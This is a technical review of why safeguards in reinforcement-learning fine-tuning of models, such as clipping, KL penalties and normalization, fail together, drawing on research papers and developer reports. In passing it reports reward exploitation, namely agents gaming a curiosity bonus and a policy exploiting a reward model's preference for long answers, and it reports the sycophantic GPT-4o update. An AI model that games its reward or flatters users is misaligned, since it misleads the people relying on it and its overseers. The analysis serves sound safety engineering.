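In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) recorded what happens inside a PPO policy network as it collapses. They trained agents on six Atari games and four robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, with five random seeds per setting. They used clipping and normalized the advantages over each mini-batch. The agents learned from scratch, so there was no reference model for a KL penalty.

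The researchers tracked the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer and describe the current state, such as a game screen or a robot's position. The feature rank is the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the variation in the features across a batch. At a rank of 1, the features of all states lie along a single line, and the network can barely distinguish between the states.

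The inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons grew during training in every environment. Feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups (four robots, each with two kinds of neuron). Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots, so rank sometimes fell without a collapse. Taking more passes over each batch made both problems appear sooner.

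While the rank was healthy, it had no clear relation to how far probability ratios fell below the clipping range. At single-digit ranks, the ratios fell much further. For the robots, ratios approached zero and infinity before the collapse, far outside the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2, and their averages had to be capped at 10⁻¹² and 10¹² for plotting. Clipping therefore failed at about the same time as the features and the policy, but the measurements do not show that it failed first.

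After a collapse, the ratios returned to the permitted range because the network had almost stopped changing. A developer who checked the ratios only then would find nothing wrong. The collapsed Atari policies also had high entropy, unlike the policies in an entropy collapse. Most neurons in the last layer had stopped responding, so the policies chose actions almost at random in every state.

Further training did not repair these networks. Moalla and colleagues trained saved checkpoints to imitate a randomly initialized network, and the error left after this training rose sharply around the collapse because the policy had lost much of its ability to learn anything new.

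### How one update pushes another past its limit

Because a network's outputs share the same weights, updates on other states can push an action's ratio past the clipping limit. Moalla and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, x and y, and a network whose rank has fallen to 1. A single number φ describes each state, with φ = 1 for x and φ = 3 for y. The network chooses between two actions, and

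P(first action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zφ))

where z is a weight that training adjusts. Suppose z starts at 0, the first action has a positive advantage in both states, and the clipping limit is 1.1. Each probability starts at 0.5 and should stop at 0.55.

| z | Probability in x | Ratio in x | Probability in y | Ratio in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.067 | 0.517 | 1.03 | 0.550 | 1.10 |
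| 0.201 | 0.550 | 1.10 | 0.646 | 1.29 |

State y reaches its limit first, and clipping removes its gradient. State x is still below its limit, so its updates keep raising z, which raises y's ratio to 1.29. If the network represented the two states along separate directions, each would have its own weight, and the action's probability would stop at 0.55 in both. If φ were −1 for y, raising the action's probability in x would lower it in y, and the probability could end up below 0.5 in one of the states despite the positive advantage there.

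A KL limit within the batch would handle this case better. If training stopped once the average KL divergence over the two states reached 0.01, it would stop at a z of about 0.13, when the ratio in y is 1.19. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved in each state, whichever update moved it, and reaching the limit stops all updates. The limit can therefore compensate for a weakness of clipping, even though both use the trainer's log-probabilities.

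### Keeping the features stable

To test whether the features were responsible, Moalla and colleagues penalized changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer since the batch was collected, a method they call Proximal Feature Optimization. In 15 runs on each of the two Atari games where they highlight its effect, the penalty raised the rank, kept ratios closer to the permitted range and eliminated the performance collapses.

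This is stronger evidence than timing, because changing the features changed how well clipping worked. However, limiting changes in the features also limits changes in the policy, so the penalty may have worked partly as a second restraint on update size. Resetting the optimizer's running averages after each batch also raised the rank on Atari but did not reliably prevent collapse.

Moalla and colleagues tested only small networks, none of them transformers, the architecture behind language models. The robot policies had two layers of 64 units. None of the networks used normalization layers, which rescale activations rather than rewards. Language models do use these layers, which could interrupt the growth in activations that preceded the loss of rank.

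### Feature rank in language models

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' feature vectors often point in similar directions, so an update on one token can easily affect others. This meets one condition for the two-state example, but strongly aligned feature vectors do not by themselves imply a collapse.

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured rank directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate web pages, using GRPO with clipping but without division by the standard deviation. The model completed 49.1% of test episodes before this training. The table shows the results without a KL penalty, with rank measured in a late layer.

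| Learning rate | Success after training | Rank in a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 33.3% | fell from about 9 to nearly 1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | same as before training or higher |

Loss of rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse. The more complete failure left the rank intact. In an 8-billion-parameter model, rank fell to about 2 at learning rates that harmed the smaller model, but the most likely next token stayed the same in 78–95% of cases.

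Gan and colleagues also restored parts of the model trained at 10⁻⁵ to their original weights. Success on tasks of medium difficulty rose from 11% to 37% when they restored the attention layers and to 40% when they restored the feed-forward layers. Restoring equally large random sets of weights gave an average of 19%. These results locate the damage in the weights but do not show that the loss of rank caused the failures. Whether low rank makes clipping ineffective also appears to be untested in language models.

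The KL penalty can protect a run when clipping fails, as it did in this experiment. At the higher learning rate, success fell to zero with clipping alone but stayed at 49.1% with a KL penalty of 0.05. With the penalty, however, every test episode had the same outcome as before training, so the model gained nothing.

Clipping also has a weakness that does not depend on rank. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a likely token's probability can change a lot while its ratio stays near 1. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 gives a ratio of only 1.19, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 moves far less probability but gives a ratio of 2.

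### Mismatch grows during training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Precision* that training-inference mismatch grows as the policy changes, although experiments that compare runs with and without mismatch can make it look like a fixed property of the software. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using no KL penalty and only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

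In the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities widened at about step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. The gradient also grew, although it normally shrinks as a model fits its training data. The programs and their number format had not changed. Switching to a 16-bit format with finer rounding did not prevent the collapse.

Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. Zhang and colleagues explain that the expected progress from an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, but the harm from gradient noise is proportional to the square of the rate. Halving the rate therefore roughly halves the progress but cuts the harm to a quarter.

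Their schedule starts at the full learning rate, because a low rate would waste the early part of training, when the run is stable. It then halves the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. They set the interval based on a sudden increase in answer length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Numerical differences can accumulate more over longer answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this bound ninefold.

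The increase came at about step 110 in the smaller model. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. In the larger model, the increase came at about step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The team recommends an interval 1.8 times the number of steps before the increase. That figure is a fit to runs from only two models and still needs testing on others.

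The schedule also worked alongside importance sampling. One version, which ignores tokens with large ratios, had failed to prevent a collapse, but adding the schedule stabilized training. Truncated importance sampling prevented the collapse by itself, and adding the schedule further improved accuracy.

#### Mismatch is partly an internal cause

The VeXact comparison showed that removing mismatch can prevent a decline, so mismatch is a cause of failure. The learning-rate experiment shows that training also affects how large the mismatch becomes. Both results fit a feedback loop in which small rounding differences distort the updates, and the updates move the weights into regions where rounding matters more. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not directly measure the properties of those regions.

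Training itself can increase mismatch, whereas running a power plant's pumps does not create more debris in its water intake. The probability of harmful mismatch depends on the learning rate, the length of the answers and the length of the run, so a short test can find only a small mismatch and miss the danger. But a developer can weaken this common cause of safeguard failure by lowering the learning rate, without repairing each affected safeguard separately.

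### When a safeguard contributes to the collapse

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that clipping may itself increase mismatch. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics without a KL penalty and with four updates per batch, so clipping could take effect. Mismatch, measured as the standard deviation across tokens of the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, rose from 0.014 to 0.027. In a dense 7-billion-parameter model, it barely changed over the same number of steps (0.0106 to 0.0108).

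Dong and colleagues argue that the growth comes from giving some tokens the wrong weight. If a rule multiplies each token's contribution to the objective by a weight, it adds the following amount to what training maximizes:

sum over tokens of contribution × (weight − 1)

Clipping effectively sets the weight to 0 for some tokens and leaves it at 1 for the rest. If it mostly affects unlikely tokens, it consistently favours certain kinds of tokens for reasons unrelated to the reward. Training can then increase the objective without improving the answers.

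The team first varied the upper clipping limit. Mismatch grew fastest at a limit of 1.2, slower at 1.24 and slowest at 1.28. It did not grow abnormally under GSPO, which clips whole answers.

A further experiment started from the stable GSPO set-up and changed only the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1. Multiplying that weight by 1.2, 2 or 3 made the mismatch grow again, and larger factors made it grow faster. Performance fell and did not recover. Setting the weight to zero also increased the mismatch. Random weights that averaged 1 did not increase it, which agrees with the finding in *Clipping Bottleneck* that random noise in update sizes does little harm.

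These experiments show that systematically wrong weights can cause mismatch to grow. The evidence that ordinary clipping does so is less direct, because changing the clipping limit also changes how quickly unlikely tokens gain probability. Mismatch is larger for those tokens, so the limit could affect mismatch in more than one way. If Dong and colleagues are right, clipping increases mismatch, which makes the ratios it clips less reliable.

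The evidence that normalization can cause a collapse is clearer. Yu Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents with GRPO on tasks such as finding and moving household objects in a text-based world. Agents got a reward for completing the task and a small bonus when their predictions of the next observation improved. When every attempt in a group failed, rewards differed only because of this bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions.

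Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges such differences, however small. If all eight attempts fail and only one earns a bonus, that attempt's advantage is about +2.65 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every run collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

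Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the bonus, so normalization was necessary for the failure. But normalization did harm only with a particular kind of reward, and ordinary runs without the bonus did not collapse.

### Which signals move early enough to stop a run

A stopping rule needs a signal that changes early and rarely changes the same way during healthy training, even if the signal does not measure the cause of the collapse. The following table compares signals from several studies. The lead times are only a rough guide because the studies used different tasks and definitions of collapse.

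| Signal | When it moved | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | at the collapse, or not at all in the over-optimized runs of *Secrets of RLHF* | can rise while quality falls |
| KL from the previous policy | stayed flat for about 700 steps while reward fell in a VeXact comparison run | can miss mismatch |
| Gradient norm | with or after the fall in reward in two tasks studied by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*; rose with mismatch in Zhang and colleagues | often too late |
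| Entropy | often before the fall in reward in Wang and colleagues | can fall or rise before a collapse |
| Spread of rewards | about 50 steps early in two tasks, but no warning in a third, in Wang and colleagues | also shrinks when a policy masters a task |
| Answer length | about 190 steps before the collapse in Zhang and colleagues | also rises in successful reasoning runs |
| Held-out score | at the collapse in Zhang and colleagues | takes extra computation |

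KL divergence from the reference model rose in the over-optimized runs of *Secrets of RLHF*, but it also rises when a policy is learning normally.

The *RAGEN* experiments give the clearest timings. Wang and colleagues trained small language models on games and other interactive tasks. When they used PPO on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40. The average reward collapsed at step 90, and the gradient norm spiked at about the same time. In a simpler choice task, the spread of rewards reached its lowest point at step 70, the reward peaked at step 120 and the gradient norm spiked at step 170. Wang and colleagues report that recovery was unlikely by then.

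One experiment tested whether low variation in rewards contributes to the collapse. Keeping only the 75% of prompts with the most varied rewards extended stable training on Frozen Lake from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping only 50% prevented the collapse. This suggests that prompts with little reward variation do harm, although removing them also reduced the number of updates. The evidence on answer length is mainly a correlation over time and a bound on the possible error. None of these studies held length constant while leaving everything else the same.

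Feature rank is less promising as an alarm. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) damaged a small language model through supervised training, without RL. Training it repeatedly on the same eight examples increased its loss on held-out text by 75%, yet one measure of rank nearly doubled. A monitor that flagged either a rise or a fall in rank detected every kind of damage, but it gave an earlier warning than the held-out loss in only one of nine tests. It also raised false alarms on healthy runs.

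Combining signals may work better than relying on one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL fine-tuning, recommends monitoring entropy, reward spread, KL divergence and gradient norm, with limits set before the run. According to the guide, these signals usually give 30 to 100 steps of warning. Yu Wang tested an early-warning rule on new runs and detected all three collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

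Even at that false-alarm rate, nearly half of the rule's alarms could be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 runs would collapse and the rule detects all of them. If it also stops one in eleven of the 90 healthy runs, about eight of its 18 alarms will be false. Lowering the learning rate after an alarm, and stopping the run only if the held-out score then falls, would reduce the harm from false alarms.

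Developers who stop a run in time may also be unable to continue training. Dong and colleagues, like the GSPO team, found that neither returning to an earlier checkpoint nor changing the training data prevented another collapse. Early stopping can still preserve the best model found so far, but developers must change the conditions that led to the collapse before resuming.

When the concern is mismatch between the trainer and the sampler, answer length and reward spread are better alarms to pair with clipping than entropy and KL divergence, which are usually computed from the trainer's probabilities. Like the training reward, however, answer length and reward spread lag behind the current policy when the sampler's weights are stale.

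## Reports of failed training runs

Developers' accounts of failed runs show which faults arise when nobody introduces them on purpose. They rarely include the controlled comparisons needed to prove a cause, but they do describe how the team noticed the problem and what it tried. Reports of experiments usually leave out these details.

### A bug that reversed the reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. They had people pick the best of four continuations, trained a reward model on those choices, and used PPO to train the policy on the reward minus a KL penalty. A bug in reorganized code then reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

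A reversed penalty should drive the policy away from the reference model, yet the team reports that training still held the policy close to natural language. This makes sense if the penalty changed sign twice, once by itself and once as part of the total. With r for the reward model's score and K for the penalty, the policy could be maximizing one of three things:

correct code: r − K

total reversed: −(r − K) = −r + K

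penalty and total both reversed: −(r + K) = −r − K

In the second case, the policy is rewarded for moving away from the reference model, which leads to gibberish. In the third, the penalty works as intended, and training pushes the policy toward fluent text that people dislike. People had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

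The code that computed the total reward coupled the safeguards, because normalization, clipping and the penalty all act on that total or on advantages derived from it. PPO took four gradient steps per batch, so clipping could take effect, but it could only slow the policy's movement in the wrong direction. Better human ratings would not have helped either, because the policy would have learned more precisely what people disliked.

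The KL penalty kept working, which hid the fault. Policies that the team trained without the penalty produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Such text would have pushed the KL divergence far above 10 nats, where the team normally held its sentiment policies. An automatic KL limit could then have ended the run, but a policy that writes fluent obscenities at 10 nats would not trigger it.

The authors were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they found the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting the people who rate the text stop a run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker halt the production line. The raters were the only check that did not depend on the faulty code. When the team collected ratings during training, it also had people compare the policy's text with the original model's. A rule that ended training when the policy kept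 losing these comparisons would probably have caught the bug overnight.

### One bad token in an otherwise normal answer

*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a collapse that the reward did not cause. Meituan was training a model that handles text, images and sound, using GRPO with clipping and no KL penalty in the published objective. During training on questions about images, entropy rose sharply, the answers filled with garbled text and the reward fell.

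The team traced the collapse to a mismatch between training and inference on a few tokens, sometimes only one per answer. The sampler assigned each of these tokens a probability above 0.4, while the trainer assigned it about 0.01. On the remaining tokens, the two differed by only about 0.001. So the sampler often produced a token that the trainer would almost never produce, then continued the answer from it. Once these answers entered the training data, updates made the unlikely tokens more likely, and the next batches contained more of them.

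Two forms of importance sampling, including the truncated kind, delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps, probably because they correct the wrong tokens. The bad token has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025, so its contribution to the update is already small. The tokens after it have ratios near 1 and keep their full weight, even though they continue corrupted text. Clipping has the same weakness because it is also applied to each token separately.

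Averaging the ratios over the whole answer doesn't help, because it hides a single low ratio. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 0.025 and the other 999 have a ratio of exactly 1, the geometric mean is 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.996. The team warns that corrections for whole answers can fail in this way.

Strict filtering prevented the collapse. One filter discards an entire answer if the two programs' probabilities for any single token differ by more than a fixed amount. Another discards answers whose entropy is several standard deviations above the batch average. If most of a batch becomes garbled, that average rises too, and garbled answers no longer stand out to the second filter. The first filter avoids this weakness because its threshold is fixed.

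Entropy, gradient norm and mismatch rose together in these runs. Because the same few tokens could raise all three, the combined rise would have been weaker evidence of a problem than three independent warnings.

### Four different failures in one project

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from MiniMax, describes several failures with different causes. The recipe used no KL penalty, so the main safeguards were normalization and some form of clipping.

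In one failed run, the reward did not rise. The team plotted the trainer's probability for each token against the sampler's and found a correlation of a little over 0.9, although the probabilities should have been identical. They checked the network layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation above 0.99, and the reward began to rise. Khatri and colleagues later measured the benefit of the same fix. Smaller models with a standard design had not shown the problem, so a trial run on one of them would have falsely reassured the team.

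MiniMax also found that the default optimizer settings could prevent training from converging. The AdamW optimizer divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in the veRL framework. Most gradients in this model were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. For a gradient of that size, the default constant shrinks the weight update to about a millionth of normal, whereas a constant of 10⁻¹⁵ leaves about 91% of it. None of the four safeguards corrects this fault, because they guard against a policy that moves too far or in the wrong direction. Every team that keeps a framework's defaults is exposed to the same fault, which makes the framework a coupling factor between projects.

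Clipping itself caused the third failure. Words that a model uses to reconsider its reasoning, such as "However" and "Wait", had low probabilities in the base model, so their ratios rose quickly. After the first update on a batch, these ratios passed the clipping limit, and the words lost their gradient for the rest of the batch's 16 rounds of updates. As a result, the policy failed to develop long reasoning. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less than the team wanted, so they replaced ordinary clipping with CISPO, which keeps every token's gradient. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes newer models that still use an adapted version of CISPO.

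#### Long wrong answers

The fourth failure occurred when MiniMax raised the limit on answer length in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in each stage, the ends of answers became garbled. The team attributed this to the combination of normalizing advantages and weighting every token equally.

In a hypothetical group of eight answers, the four correct ones have 20,000 tokens each and the four wrong ones have 40,000. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. These advantages balance across answers but not across tokens, because the wrong answers contain twice as many. Only wrong answers continue past token 20,000, so every update there makes the sampled token less likely without indicating what the policy should write instead.

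This complicates the case for removing GRPO's division by answer length, as Dr. GRPO does, because without that division long wrong answers can dominate the update. MiniMax partly restored equal weight for each answer, tightened the limits on gradients and token weights, and stopped generation after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 0.99, a sign of endless repetition. It made these changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

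The project also had a problem with its reward model, which gave higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality on tasks that a program could not check. Tests before training often failed to predict whether the policy would exploit this bias. The team therefore monitored answer length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without getting better. The team's other defences included normalizing and clipping values.

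### Damage that a checkpoint preserves

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers a much larger model, a trillion-parameter mixture of experts trained with GRPO over thousands of steps. The published objective includes group normalization and clipping but no KL penalty. Microsoft AI describes five sources of instability.

| Fault | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small numerical differences between sampler and trainer | built up until the run diverged | restart by self-distillation; later, better numerical software |
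| Sampler excludes unlikely tokens, trainer does not | could diverge within a few steps | trainer excludes the same tokens |
| Very large ratios that ordinary clipping allows | sudden spikes in the gradient | a second limit, at a ratio of 50 |
| Foreign words in the model's reasoning | accompanied spikes in mismatch | a reward for consistent language |
| Long answers arrive late and are stale | less stable training | learning rate cut from 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

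The second fault shows how clipping can miss a small error. Developers often use top-p sampling, which ignores the least likely tokens. Microsoft AI kept the most likely tokens that together held at least 97% of the probability, and the sampler scaled their probabilities up to total 100%. If the trainer still counts every token and nothing else differs, each sampled token has a ratio between 0.97 and 1. The clipping range started at 0.4, so this error would never trigger clipping. But the errors all lower the ratio, so over 1,000 tokens they could reduce the ratio for the whole answer to as little as 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

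The third fault comes from updates that ordinary clipping is designed not to limit, those that pull a ratio back toward the range. A token with a negative advantage that has become 200 times as likely can outweigh the rest of the batch, so the second limit discards such tokens.

#### Restarting from text instead of weights

Going back to an earlier checkpoint often failed to rescue a collapsed run, as it did for the GSPO team and for Dong and colleagues. Microsoft AI found that some instabilities were already present in the weights many steps before performance fell.

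The team instead restarted by self-distillation. It collected about a million successful answers that the policy had written during RL fine-tuning, trained a model from before that stage to imitate them, and resumed RL from the resulting model. This transferred the learned behavior without reusing the old weights. Answers from several late checkpoints worked best. Answers from the final checkpoint alone gave weaker results, possibly because they were less varied, and answers from very early checkpoints also hurt performance.

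In reliability terms, self-distillation is a barrier against coupling, because the text it trains on carries mostly the policy's skill, whereas a checkpoint also carries its numerical damage. The method relies on the answers being sound, so it would not repair over-optimization unless someone filtered out answers that had exploited the reward. Microsoft AI notes that the process allows such filtering. Collapses that required a restart became less frequent as the team improved its algorithms and software.

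#### Clipping controlled by a monitor

Microsoft AI also made the upper clipping limit depend on entropy, because a low limit can cause entropy to collapse and a high one can make it explode. A controller raises the limit when entropy is below a target and lowers it when entropy is above the target, keeping the limit between 2.5 and 5. In an 800-step example, the controller regulated entropy effectively.

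However, the controller estimates entropy by weighting each token by its probability ratio, the same quantity that clipping limits. An error in the ratios could therefore also distort the limit applied to them. Microsoft AI does not report such a failure, but a fixed limit would not have this dependency.

A filter on the training questions limits how large an advantage normalization can produce. Without it, with groups of 128 answers and rewards of 0 or 1, the only correct answer in a group would get an advantage of about 11.3. The filter drops groups in which fewer than 10% of answers are correct, which reduces the maximum advantage to 3.

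### PPO failures despite a KL penalty

None of the three recent recipes relied on a KL penalty, so we cannot tell from them whether one would have prevented the collapses. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a KL penalty in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO to be helpful and harmless. They had first fine-tuned the model on preferred answers to make training more stable, but many runs still collapsed. The policy suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences, the average answer became shorter, and the reward dropped.

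Across more than 20 runs, Lin and colleagues found that a weaker penalty allowed a higher final reward between 0.05 and 0.3. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than with a penalty of 0.05. The penalty therefore protected against collapse only above a certain strength, which the developer could find only after some runs failed. Training was also unstable with batches of 128 or 2,048 answers, while 512 worked better.

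The team did not establish the root cause. Its main clue was that the value network's error rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. Like a wrong reward score, a bad prediction distorts the advantage in a way that normalization and clipping do not correct. It can also outweigh a KL penalty inside the reward. If the penalty lowers an answer's reward by 0.1 but the value network predicts a reward 2 points too low, together they raise the advantage by 1.9, and the update still favours the answer. The evidence fits a collapse caused by the value network, but the network might also have failed because the policy was already changing too fast.

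Several attempted repairs support the second possibility as much as the first. Raising, lowering or gradually changing the value network's learning rate made no significant difference. Restarting helped somewhat. The team went back three iterations, replaced the value network with a new one, and trained only that network for one iteration before resuming. The policy then reached a much higher reward, but training usually collapsed again after another 10 to 20 iterations. Either the new value network failed in the same way or, as at Microsoft, the problem was already in the policy's weights.

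Lin and colleagues ran three random seeds for their main PPO results and kept the best model. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but it leaves the failed runs out of the headline results. The team described these failures in an appendix.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

A model can also train stably and still be unfit for release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that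 its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Users' approval influenced both the training reward and the trial, so an answer that pleased people without helping them could do well in both. The expert testers, who used a different standard, came closest to catching the problem.

### What case reports leave out

These accounts cannot show how often safeguards fail together, because people mostly write about runs that went wrong. Suppose developers do 1,000 training runs with two safeguards. Each safeguard fails in 10% of runs, independently of the other, and a run collapses only if both fail. About 10 runs would collapse, and both safeguards would have failed in all of them. Someone who read only about those runs could wrongly conclude that the failures were linked.

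| Outcome | Runs | Likely to appear in a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards work | 810 | no |
| One fails and the other saves the run | 180 | rarely |
| Both fail and the run collapses | 10 | sometimes |

Both safeguards failed in all ten collapses, so someone who reads only about those runs will think the failures are completely dependent, even though they are independent. The 180 runs in which only one safeguard failed would correct this impression, but they look like ordinary successes, and even the developers may not know that a safeguard failed.

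Published cases are also mostly ones that somebody solved. MiniMax, Meituan and Microsoft described their failures in reports that introduced a working model. A team that never found the cause, or gave up on the model, has less reason to publish. Faults in training may therefore be harder to diagnose and repair than these reports suggest. Lin and colleagues are a partial exception, since they list failed attempts and leave the cause open.

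Training-inference mismatch may be prominent in these reports partly because it is easy to recognize. The training and inference programs should give the same token the same probability, so a developer can measure the error directly. A developer can't check a slightly wrong reward in this way without paying for better judgments. Mismatch also has remedies that take only a few lines of code, which makes it an attractive subject for a technical report.

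Case reports are much stronger evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. The reversed reward in GPT-2's training is enough to prove that a policy can become as bad as possible while its KL penalty works correctly. Estimating how common such failures are would require records of near misses, including runs in which one safeguard failed and another prevented any harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database includes some near misses at power plants because it also counts badly degraded components. Fine-tuning teams could collect similar evidence by testing each safeguard separately during runs that appear healthy.
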